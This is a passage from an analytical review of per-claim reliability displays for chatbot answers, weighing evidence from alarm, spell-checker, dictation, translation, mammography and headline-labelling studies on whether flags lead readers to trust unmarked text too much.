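Flags that are nearly always right could lead readers to trust unmarked text too much. Suppose 100 claims in 1,000 are false, and a scorer flags ten of the false ones and none of the true ones. Readers who check the flags will find every one justified. If they behave like the students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study, they will begin to trust the unmarked text as well. But 90 of the remaining 990 claims are false, so the unmarked text is 91% true, compared with 90% before flagging. Readers would be judging the unmarked text by the accuracy of the flags, which is almost no guide to how many errors the scorer missed.

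### When a display is worse than no display

People can do worse with an aid than without one. Schuler describes a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon that used 35 data points from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability accounted for 41% of the variance. People did better with the aid than without it when it was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse when it was right less often.

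People could avoid this loss by ignoring a bad aid, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on one even when they would do better without it.

The 70% figure doesn't work as a standard for claim scorers when errors are rare. If 90% of claims are true, a scorer that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. The relevant measure for a text display is how many errors the scorer finds, compared with how many the reader would have found alone.

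In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 are false. A scorer flags 70% of the false claims (70) and 10% of the true ones (90), or 160 in all. Of the 840 unmarked claims, 30 (3.6%) are false.

Without the display, a reader who checked 40% of the claims at random would make 400 checks, find 40 of the errors and accept the other 60. A reader who uses the display and checks only the flagged claims makes 160 checks and accepts 30 errors, half as many.

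Now suppose the scorer flags only 30% of the false claims. A reader who checks every flag and nothing else finds 30 errors and accepts 70, which is ten more than with no display. Yet this scorer classifies 84% of the claims correctly, which is above Wickens and Dixon's 70%.

The break-even rule is simple if the reader checks every flag and ignores unmarked text. Let *h* be the hit rate and *s* the share of errors the reader would have caught without the display. The display reduces the number of accepted errors only if

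*h* > *s*

In this example *s* is 40%, so a hit rate of 70% helps and one of 30% does harm. A scorer has to catch more errors to help a careful reader. An editor who would have caught 80% of the errors alone will catch fewer by relying on a scorer that catches 70%, while someone who would have checked nothing gains from any scorer that catches an error.

Real readers will probably check some flags and some unmarked claims. If they check a share *c* of the flagged claims and a share *u* of the unmarked ones, both chosen at random, the display helps when

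*hc* + (1 − *h*)*u* > *s*

The first term is the share of errors caught through flags, and the second is the share caught in unmarked text. This version also shows how the cry-wolf effect could reduce the number of errors caught. With the better scorer, about 44% of flags are justified. Most of Bliss and colleagues' participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If readers did the same with flags, checking 44% of them and no unmarked text, they would catch about 31 errors. Even with a scorer whose hit rate is 70%, they would then catch fewer errors than by checking 40% of the claims at random.

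The table compares some of these habits. In the third row, the reader checks every flag and then uses the remaining checks on randomly chosen unmarked claims.

| What the reader does | False claims accepted, 70% hit rate | False claims accepted, 30% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Has no display and checks 400 claims at random | 60 | 60 |
| Checks every flag and nothing else | 30 | 70 |
| Checks every flag, then unmarked claims, up to 400 checks | 21 | 48 |
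| Checks half the flags and nothing else | 65 | 85 |

In the third row, even the poor scorer helps a reader who keeps making 400 checks, because a quarter of the claims it flags are false, compared with a tenth of all claims. The reader in the second row accepts more errors because he or she makes 280 fewer checks. Checking about one unmarked claim in seven would be enough to break even.

The calculation assumes that a check always settles whether a claim is true and that readers working alone choose claims at random. Knowledgeable readers would do better than random because some false claims look suspicious to them. Their *s* would be higher, so they would need a higher hit rate from a display.

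### When it is reasonable to accept unmarked text

Defenders of displays can reply that checking less is often the right response to better information. If unmarked claims are more reliable than the answer as a whole, readers should be more willing to accept them, just as it is reasonable to stay in bed when a good smoke alarm is silent.

The rule from the case for displays, which compares the expected loss from accepting a claim with the time needed to check it, makes this reply more precise. Suppose again that a check takes three minutes. With no display, 10% of claims are false, so checking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 30 minutes. With the better scorer, 3.6% of unmarked claims are false, so checking one is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 84 minutes.

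If each accepted mistake would waste an hour, a sensible reader would check every claim without the display but only the flagged claims with it. With the display, that reader would accept 30 false claims that checking everything would have caught. But finding those 30 would take 840 checks, or 42 hours, to avoid 30 hours of wasted time.

Each of those 30 acceptances still counts as over-reliance, but the habit that produced them is reasonable, even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. The habit itself becomes over-reliance when readers don't check claims that would be worth checking given how often unmarked text is actually wrong.

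With the poorer scorer, about 8% of unmarked claims are false, and checking them becomes worthwhile once a missed error would lose the reader about 38 minutes. A reader who would lose an hour and checks only the flags is now making a mistake. The screen may look much the same with either scorer, showing 160 flags in one case and 120 in the other, so the reader can't tell from the flags alone whether checking only flagged claims is enough. The same problem arises in a passage that was never scored, because the absence of flags there carries no information.

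Schuler's coefficient gives a rough estimate of how much people would change their behaviour if they responded only to the accuracy of unmarked text. The better scorer raises that accuracy from 90% to 96.4%, which would increase blind acceptance by about six percentage points. The poorer one raises it to 92%, which would increase blind acceptance by about two points. These estimates extrapolate a long way from alarm experiments, but neither increase would come close to ending checking altogether.

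A display would therefore do serious harm only if readers responded to it much more strongly than the accuracy of the unmarked text justifies. Some evidence suggests they could. Students in Meyer's study kept responding to invalid warnings, and those in Wiczorek and colleagues' study judged green cues by the quality of red ones. Experiments with spell-checkers, mammograms and labelled headlines provide more direct evidence on whether people neglect what a tool leaves unmarked.

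Dixon and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that people can avoid this shift. Participants whose aid missed most failures went along with its silence on only 5% of the failures it missed. They caught the rest by watching the gauge, which made their tracking somewhat worse. By contrast, participants whose aid gave false alarms went along with 35% of those alarms.

Dixon and colleagues gave those students help that chatbot users normally lack. They told the students that the aid was imperfect and which kind of error it tended to make, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student's response was correct.

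## The case that generative models break the assumptions of alarm research

Dixon and colleagues could tell their students which kind of error the aid tended to make because they had scripted every error. Nobody can do this for a chatbot, and the third position in the debate starts from that difference. Supporters of per-claim displays need scores that mean the same thing from one answer to the next, while critics predict how readers will treat unmarked text from experiments in which the absence of an alarm had a fixed predictive value. If the error rates of a language model and its scorer vary with the subject and the wording of the question, neither side can rely much on alarm research.

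Dixon and colleagues' experiment also illustrates six things that alarm researchers could usually take for granted:

- The event had a definition and a known truth. The gauge either left its safe range or didn't.
- Each event was separate. A failure on one trial had no bearing on the next.
- Students could inspect the raw data. The gauge was hard to read, but it was on the screen.
- The aid's errors were independent of whatever it monitored. Nothing that caused a failure also caused the aid to miss it.
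- The error rates were fixed. Each imperfect aid was right in 60% of its trials.
- Students got feedback after every trial.

Generated text weakens all six assumptions, though not equally.

### Claims without a settled truth

Many claims in a chatbot's answer, such as the year of Marie Curie's death, can be checked in an encyclopaedia, but others are much harder to settle. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists had published in their fields, and their full pay depended on the tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

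The correct verdicts could be found, however. Huang and colleagues then had AI systems challenge the specialists' verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. A developer who measured a scorer against the first verdicts could have got its hit rate badly wrong. Huang and colleagues also allowed the verdict "inconclusive", which doesn't fit the alarm researchers' table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences.

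*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that obscure subjects may lack any good documentation. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that even ready-made test sets for fact-checking software contain ambiguous and mislabelled items.

This assumption holds better for some of a language model's claims than for others. A hit rate for dates and places can mean much the same as one for gauge readings, but a hit rate for claims that summarize a scientific literature depends on who judged them and how long they spent.

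### Claims that depend on each other

The error rate of a text depends on how someone divides it into claims, whereas gauge readings are already separate units. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one splitting method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9.

Cutting a claim out of its text can also change whether it is true. In an explanation of geometry on a sphere, it is correct to write that the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. A scorer that receives only that sentence will probably flag it. Under the test in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a claim can stand alone only if it means the same in isolation as in context. The triangle claim would pass if "on a sphere" were added before scoring, so better software can fix this kind of mistake.

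Chains of reasoning are harder to flag. Suppose the answer about Curie continued: "She died in 1936, so she lived to see her daughter Irène win a Nobel Prize in 1935." Irène did win the prize that year, but Curie had died in 1934. If the scorer flags only the conclusion, a reader might look up Irène's prize, find that the date is right and dismiss the flag, missing the error in the unmarked date of Curie's death.

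A false claim can also lead to a true one. "She died in 1936, so she did not live to see the Second World War" has a true conclusion and a false reason. A scorer that judges each claim separately would be right to leave the conclusion unmarked, but the reader might take the unmarked conclusion as support for the date.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, describe the same problem in mathematics, where a solution can contain a true step that follows from a false one. They propose a stricter standard that requires each claim to follow from the question, established knowledge and the claims before it. Their software graphs which claims depend on which, then removes doubtful claims while keeping those that the remaining claims depend on. On mathematics problems, it reached 90% factuality by this standard and kept at least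 80% of the original claims.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues accept that judging claims independently may suit plain recall, such as writing a biography. That is reasonable for a list of dates and prizes, but biographies also contain inferences, as the Curie example shows.

Dependence also makes errors cluster. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models were more accurate early in a long answer than later, and that later errors depended strongly on whether the earlier parts were right. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to a false claim and then defends it, even though it could recognise the claim as false in isolation. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) studied AI systems that write research reports and divided their research process into three equal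 stages. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, over 57% of the errors that led to further errors arose in the first stage.

False claims may also become harder to detect as a text develops. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false facts through a series of AI agents, each working on the previous agent's output. By the fourth stage, when the false fact had become part of an approved conclusion, the detection rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had fallen by 21.1 percentage points. Running the same checks between stages, instead of only at the end, cut the survival rate of false facts by 42.2 points. A display that colours a finished answer checks it at the end, when errors seem hardest to catch.

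### True claims that mislead together

Scoring every claim correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography of Dick Hanley, which stated that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belonged to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name, but a reader would think they were one man. Wikipedia supported every claim, so the biography still scored 100% on FActScore, a standard measure of the share of claims that a reference source supports.

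Chiang and Lee prompted models to write biographies for names that several people share. They grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checked each group against a single person's Wikipedia page. Measured this way, the accuracy of biographies from two families of open models was 8 to 16 points lower. A biography of John Hemming combined three people, and its score fell from 100% to 71%.

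The models date from 2023, and the version of ChatGPT that Chiang and Lee tested confused namesakes much less often, so current models may seldom do so. But whatever the model, a display can correctly colour two claims green even though they mislead when read together.

### What the answer leaves out

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's record. The summary gives every diagnosis and dose correctly but leaves out an allergy to penicillin. Every claim should get a high score, and changing the threshold can't flag the missing allergy because the scorer rates only claims that appear in the summary.

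*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that clinical omissions of this kind are likely to go undetected. References to the patient's record help a doctor check a claim that is present, but they don't show that something is missing.

Omissions are common. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a chatbot's answers about scholarly papers, and all ten noticed some kind of incomplete answer without prompting. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that current models are generally much better at making correct claims than at including the important ones. Standard scores don't reflect these omissions. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), answers missing key information got about the same FActScore as normal answers.

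Software can look for omissions if it has something to compare the answer with. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) tests methods for identifying facts that are in a set of reference documents but missing from an answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that answers questions from a fixed set of scientific papers and shows claims the answer omitted. Showing omissions is a useful addition to a per-claim display, but it gives the reader more text instead of marking the existing text. An open question with no fixed set of documents may also have no agreed list of what the answer should include.

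The assumption of separate units therefore fails outright for omissions, but for chains and misleading combinations it fails only if the scorer treats each claim in isolation, which better scorers don't have to do.

### Looking at the evidence

An operator who doubts an alarm can often look at what it monitors. Lee and See note that people can divide their attention between the raw data and automation that points things out, such as a system that highlights possible targets.

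To check a chatbot's answer, a reader needs evidence from outside the answer, such as a book, a database or a web page, and assessing that evidence may take a long time. Huang and colleagues note that checking one claim in a research report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims.

Reading a model's explanation is quicker than reading evidence but can't replace it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether difficult claims were true or false. People who read an explanation by ChatGPT did about as well overall as people who read passages from Wikipedia (74% and 73% correct), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages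 and 49% for those who had no help.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had no means of checking them. An explanation arguing for the answer raised the share of correct answers they accepted from 61% to 75%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that it also raised the share of wrong answers they accepted, from about 53% to 58%. An explanation arguing both for and against the answer did better, with participants accepting 68% of correct answers and about 47% of wrong ones. Each group had 25 people, so the smaller differences could be chance.

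Source links restore access to raw data for many everyday questions, so generative models weaken this assumption more than they break it. The effort of checking still matters, as it did for Manzey and colleagues' busier participants.

### A scorer that shares the model's mistakes

A claim scorer might well miss an error for the same reason the language model made it. If the scorer is also a language model, it may have learned the same false claim from the same text. Smoke alarms don't have this problem, because what starts a fire doesn't also make the alarm miss it.

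Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others, and found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself.

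Better models don't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

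A short calculation shows how much this could matter to a display. Suppose a writer and a scorer are each wrong about a share *p* of claims, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. When the writer is wrong, the chance that the scorer is wrong too is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 8% and the errors are independent, the scorer's hit rate is 92%, meaning it catches 92% of the writer's errors. If *r* is 0.56, its hit rate is only about 40%. The scorer judges 92% of all claims correctly in both cases, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors it will catch. The real hit rate for a text display could be higher or lower, because judging single claims is a different task from choosing between two responses.

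One remedy is a scorer that is less like the writer. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right about two-thirds of the time, so a scorer built from one would produce many more false alarms.

Outside evidence is a better remedy because a scorer that compares a claim with a document doesn't have to depend on what a model remembers. The scorer can still share the writer's mistake if the document contains it, as may happen with a myth that is widespread on the web. The assumption of independence fails outright for a scorer that consults no outside evidence, especially one that uses the writer's own probabilities.

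### Two topics that look the same

When a model and its scorer share errors, changes in the model's error rate are harder to notice. If the model has little information about an obscure topic, it will make more mistakes there, and a scorer with the same gaps will catch fewer of them.

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims about a familiar topic and 1,000 about an obscure one. On the familiar topic, 10% of the claims are false and the scorer catches 70% of those, like the better scorer in the critics' case. On the obscure topic, 30% of the claims are false and the scorer catches 30% of those. On both topics, it wrongly flags 10% of the true claims.

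| | Familiar topic | Obscure topic |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 300 |
| False claims flagged | 70 | 90 |
| True claims flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Total flags | 160 | 160 |
| Unmarked claims | 840 | 840 |
| False claims left unmarked | 30 | 210 |
| Share of unmarked claims that are false | 3.6% | 25% |
| Share of flags that are justified | 44% | 56% |

The display looks equally reassuring on both topics, but the unmarked text contains seven times as many errors on the obscure one. If a check takes three minutes, checking an unmarked claim is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 12 minutes on the obscure topic, or more than 84 minutes on the familiar one.

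Counting the flags can't help, because many combinations of error rates produce the same count. With *h* for the hit rate, *b* for the base rate and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the scorer will flag 160 claims in 1,000 whenever

*b*(*h* − 0.1) = 0.06

For instance, if 20% of claims are false and the scorer catches 40% of them, there are again 160 flags, and 14% of the unmarked claims are false.

Checking the flags would make matters worse. More of them are justified on the obscure topic, so a reader who judges the scorer by its flags will think it works better there. If that reader behaved like the students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study, they would then trust unmarked text most where it is least reliable.

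Knowing the average error rate would not help much either. Across the two topics together, 14% of unmarked claims are false. A reader who expected that rate on both topics would expect four times the actual number of errors on the familiar topic and little more than half the actual number on the obscure one. Showing a score for every claim would reveal the difference only if the scores stayed calibrated on both topics.

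The numbers are invented, and how much real scorers vary between topics has to be measured. But the example shows that reliability can change a lot without any visible change on the screen.

### What alarm researchers can reply

Alarm researchers can fairly object that their devices were never as stable as this argument suggests. Meyer and Bitan showed in *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (2002) that operators change the predictive value of a warning even when the device stays the same. Someone who runs a process well prevents most of the events that should trigger an alarm, so a larger share of the remaining alarms are false.

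Researchers have also studied aids whose reliability changed without notice, as it might in bad weather or after a cyberattack. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. In some groups, the adviser's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. The students' estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction but never fully caught up with the changes.

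These students learned after every decision whether the adviser had been right. Chatbot users seldom get feedback like that, and the error rate can change between two questions as they move from a familiar topic to an obscure one. Readers could manage changing error rates if they soon found out about their mistakes, and the lack of feedback would matter less if somebody could measure the error rates once and publish them. Unlike chatbots, most of the devices in alarm research provide prompt feedback or have stable error rates.

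Lee and See's theory accommodates change better than the experimental figures do. Their concept of temporal specificity allows for changing capability, and they describe training that helped air traffic controllers learn when a decision aid was reliable. Researchers still apply the theory directly to chatbots, as in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). But the theory describes well-placed trust, and the readers in the two-topic example lack the information to achieve it. Lee and See wrote that little research had addressed how to promote appropriate trust when a changing context affects a system's capability.

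The most practical reply is to limit the task. If a chatbot answers only from a contract that the user supplies, both the user and the scorer can check each claim against the contract. A developer can measure error rates on similar contracts, and software can search the contract for important terms that the answer left out. Most of the assumptions then hold about as well as they do for many alarms.

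Some difficulties remain. For *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked claims against nine or ten articles each, and some of their disagreements came from reasonable differences in how they read the claim or the evidence. Readers also have to use the information displayed. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, 26 researchers trusted the model less when they could see unsupported and omitted claims, but relied on its text just as much.

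With long documents, the time needed for checking becomes a problem again. A patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, and a doctor who has to read all of it to check that the summary mentions every allergy has gained little from the summary.

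## How people treat what a checking tool leaves unmarked

Critics predict that readers using a display will miss errors they would have caught without one. Testing this requires comparing how often people catch the same errors with and without a tool. Schuler's pooled results don't do this, because they compare better alarms with worse ones. Researchers have made the comparison for tools that check spelling, dictation, translations, mammograms and news headlines. Each tool marks some items, leaves the rest plain and misses some errors. It can help people catch the errors it marks and make them more likely to overlook the ones it misses, so an overall average may hide both effects.

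### Inference and attention

People could miss an unmarked error because of what they infer or where they look. If the software marks some phrases in orange but leaves a wrong date for Marie Curie's death unmarked, a reader may assume that it checked the date and found nothing wrong, and so believe the date more. Or the reader may look mainly at the orange phrases and only glance at the date, perhaps with no opinion about whether the software checked it.

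Designers could correct a mistaken inference by adding a note that unmarked text may be unchecked, but the note wouldn't help a reader who never looks at the date.

Experiments in which people judge items one at a time can separate the two mechanisms. People have to look at each item, so a change in how they judge unmarked ones probably comes from inference. Either mechanism could be at work when people search a whole page for errors. The two can also combine, since someone who infers that a passage is fine has less reason to read it closely.

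### Spell-checkers

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake.

With the checker on, students left fewer of the flagged errors in the letter, and those with low verbal test scores did as well as those with high scores. Without the checker, high scorers were much better than low scorers at finding the errors that Word missed. With the checker on, high scorers left nearly twice as many of those errors uncorrected and did no better than low scorers. Both groups also wrongly changed more of the correct passages when Word flagged them.

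The San Mateo Daily Journal reported error totals for the 33 undergraduates. High scorers averaged five errors without the software and 16 with it, while low scorers averaged 12.3 and 17. These totals are a poor measure of what happened to unmarked errors because they mix error types and, since some exceed the 15 planted items, presumably include mistakes students introduced themselves.

Half of Word's flags on this letter were wrong, yet Galletta's students still seem to have relied on the unmarked text. Wiczorek and colleagues' students, by contrast, stopped relying on green cues when red ones were less accurate. Feedback may explain the difference, since Galletta's students received none.

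The experiment used only five missed errors in one letter. It also doesn't show whether the students assumed that text Word left unmarked was correct or just moved from one wavy line to the next.

### Dictated text

Marks on doubtful words in a transcript look much like a per-claim display. Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, asked 16 people to read short paragraphs aloud to dictation software and then click on every error in the transcript. Each person checked 20 plain transcripts and 20 in which red underlining marked the words the software had rated low in confidence, with a stronger red for lower confidence. The software got about one word in 12 wrong. It corrected each error as soon as the participant clicked on it, so the experiment measured only how well people found errors.

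| Errors in the transcript | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Software unsure, so visibly underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Software confident, so not visibly underlined | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The gain on underlined errors was statistically significant. The loss on errors that weren't underlined was equally large but not significant (*p* = 0.085), and with only 16 participants it could be due to chance. Overall, underlining made no significant difference to accuracy or speed.

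These figures fit the rule from the critics' case, in which a display helps if *hc* + (1 − *h*)*u* > *s*. Here *c* is 0.92, *u* is 0.71 and *s* is 0.81, which gives

*h* > (0.81 − 0.71) / (0.92 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

Underlining would therefore help these participants if it marked more than about half of the errors. The averages in the table imply that it marked roughly 60%, which is why the overall gain was small. If the fall to 71% was only due to chance, underlining would help whatever share of the errors it marked.

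Vertanen and Kristensson think participants may have trusted the underlining and stopped checking plain words. Participants took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with underlining and 9.0 without, which suggests that they weren't skipping plain words just to finish sooner. The underlining may have drawn their attention, so that they spent more time on underlined words and less on the others, but the study didn't track eye movements.

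Vertanen and Kristensson describe an earlier dictation study by Suhm and colleagues in which highlighting didn't help people correct text faster. The software in that study got a quarter of the words wrong, and Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that users faced with so many highlights would ignore them and check everything. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) describes research in this area as still limited, with early studies finding confidence scores unreliable or only slightly helpful to users.

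### Translators

Professional translators often correct machine translations, and some software highlights the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested such highlights with 24 professionals, who corrected translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts. Half worked on translations into Italian and half on translations into Dutch. In each language, three translators had no highlights, three had highlights based on other professionals' corrections, and six had highlights from one of two automatic methods.

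The Dutch results look like the shift that critics predict. On social media posts, translators with highlights changed 7–11% of the unhighlighted text, measured in characters, while those without highlights changed 15–17% of the same passages. Italian translators with highlights changed more of the unhighlighted text than those without, 13–18% compared with 4–7%. Highlights seem to have made them edit more everywhere. With three people in each group, one unusual translator could account for much of either result.

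An edit isn't always an improvement, so Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "not" or two swapped numbers. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights 60–63%. One of the automatic methods highlighted six of the errors in both languages and missed three in both:

| Planted errors | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with this method's highlights |
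|---|---|---|
| Six that it highlighted in both languages | 61% | 78% |
| Three that it missed in both languages | 39% | 36% |

The average correction rate for the three errors that the highlighting method missed hardly changed, but the rates for individual errors did. One error was a passage that didn't belong in the translation. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only half of those using the method did. Translators using the method did better on the other two errors. Three errors are far too few to rule out a modest drop in the correction rate.

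When the highlights missed errors, some translators responded by "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". Noticing the missed errors seems to have kept them from assuming that unmarked text was correct. They could notice these errors because they had the English original beside the translation and because checking every sentence was their job.

### Wikipedia readers

WikiTrust, a tool from the late 2000s, coloured the text of Wikipedia articles by estimated reliability, making it a direct precursor of coloured claims. It scored each passage from its editing history, and its developers judged the scores by how well they predicted which text would survive later edits. The tool could therefore colour a newly added true sentence and leave an old, unnoticed mistake plain.

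Teun Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen tested WikiTrust in 2011 with an eye-tracker. Readers found coloured articles harder to read, trusted heavily coloured ones less and didn't think the tool was very useful. This is evidence that colouring can affect trust in an article, but it doesn't show how colouring affects belief in the uncoloured sentences.

Tools that rate whole articles have had mixed results. *Can you ever trust a wiki* (2008) found that showing how stable an article was, and how its editors behaved, could significantly change readers' trust. Indicators in *WikipediaViz* helped people assess an article's quality faster, with good accuracy. *Article Feedback Tool* found that a tool displaying readers' ratings had no effect on students' judgements, even in a more prominent version. The students could generally tell good articles from bad ones without the tool.

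### Mammograms

The largest losses on unmarked errors come from medical studies. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might be abnormal, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Half the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software.

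| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films, but even excluding the six hardest cases in the set, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

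Readers were not assigned to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after the first group's poor results surprised them. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy patients, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. As a rough allowance for this, subtracting the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the 25-point gap on unmarked ones would leave 16 points.

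An earlier trial with the same software, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the marks, found no significant overall effect. The City University researchers later analysed that trial further, and AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes gains and losses that depended on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

All 20 readers with the software had taken part in the trial, where it missed about three cancers in ten. In the new set it missed two in three, and nobody told the readers. Unmarked cases were also much more likely to have cancer. Nine of the 27 unmarked cases in the new set did, compared with only one or two of the unmarked cases in each of the trial's 60-case sets. Yet of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before, because fewer were distracting. This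 is a real example of the problem in the two-topic calculation, where a scorer becomes less reliable without looking any worse.

Marks in the wrong place could draw a reader's eyes away from a cancer, but the fall was larger on cases with no marks (25 points compared with 13), where this could not happen. The researchers had also told readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's output. If they did, the absence of marks could affect how they interpreted what they had already seen, but not their first search.

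Both details suggest that readers drew inferences from the absence of a mark. Alberdi and colleagues think some readers noticed an ambiguous sign and then dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. They also think others may have paid less attention to unmarked cases, but they can't tell from their data how often each happened.

### Headlines

Better evidence for inference comes from fake-news experiments in which people judged headlines one at a time. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), 5,271 American online workers saw 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines.

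The warnings lowered the average accuracy rating of the false headlines that carried them from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. This rise, which Pennycook and colleagues call the implied truth effect, was statistically significant but very small, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook.

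The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 social media users whether they would consider sharing each headline. Each person saw 16 false and 16 true headlines. One group saw no stamps, while another saw the stamp on 12 of the false headlines. The group without stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. The group with stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

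The effect is what Bayes' theorem predicts. Pennycook and colleagues built a model in which people consider how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. In a simple version without mistakes, *p* is the initial probability that a headline is true and *k* is the probability that fact-checkers examined it. The probability that a headline with no warning is true is then

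*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*))

This is the probability that an unflagged claim is true when a scorer flags a fraction *k* of false claims and no true ones. If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers examine half, a headline without a warning is 67% likely to be true. If they examine only a tenth, the figure is 53%, barely above the 50% for headlines overall.

The participants' inference was therefore partly justified. In the second experiment, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true (80%), compared with half of those in the group without stamps. The instructions also explained that unstamped headlines would include some that fact-checkers had found to be true. It was reasonable for participants to be more willing to share unstamped headlines, although this also made them more willing to share the four false ones. The results show that flags can increase belief in the errors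 they miss, but not that people trust unmarked items more than the evidence warrants.

Warnings could still do more harm than good overall if they reach too few false items. Given the effects on false headlines in the first experiment, labeling fewer than about 21% of them would raise average belief in false headlines. For sharing in the second experiment, the break-even point was about 32%. These figures assume that the effect on unmarked headlines stays the same as coverage falls, but the model predicts it would shrink if people know that coverage is low.

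Other headline studies don't all agree. In a 2019 experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, tags on some false headlines did not affect belief in untagged headlines. *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* (Lubag, 2024) describes research in which warnings and fact-checks may have made accurate news seem less credible, which is the opposite of implied truth. The evidence that warnings work on the headlines that carry them is firmer. The Psychologist reports an analysis of 21 studies, with 14,133 participants, which found that labels could slow the spread of misinformation even among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

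### Marking verified items as well

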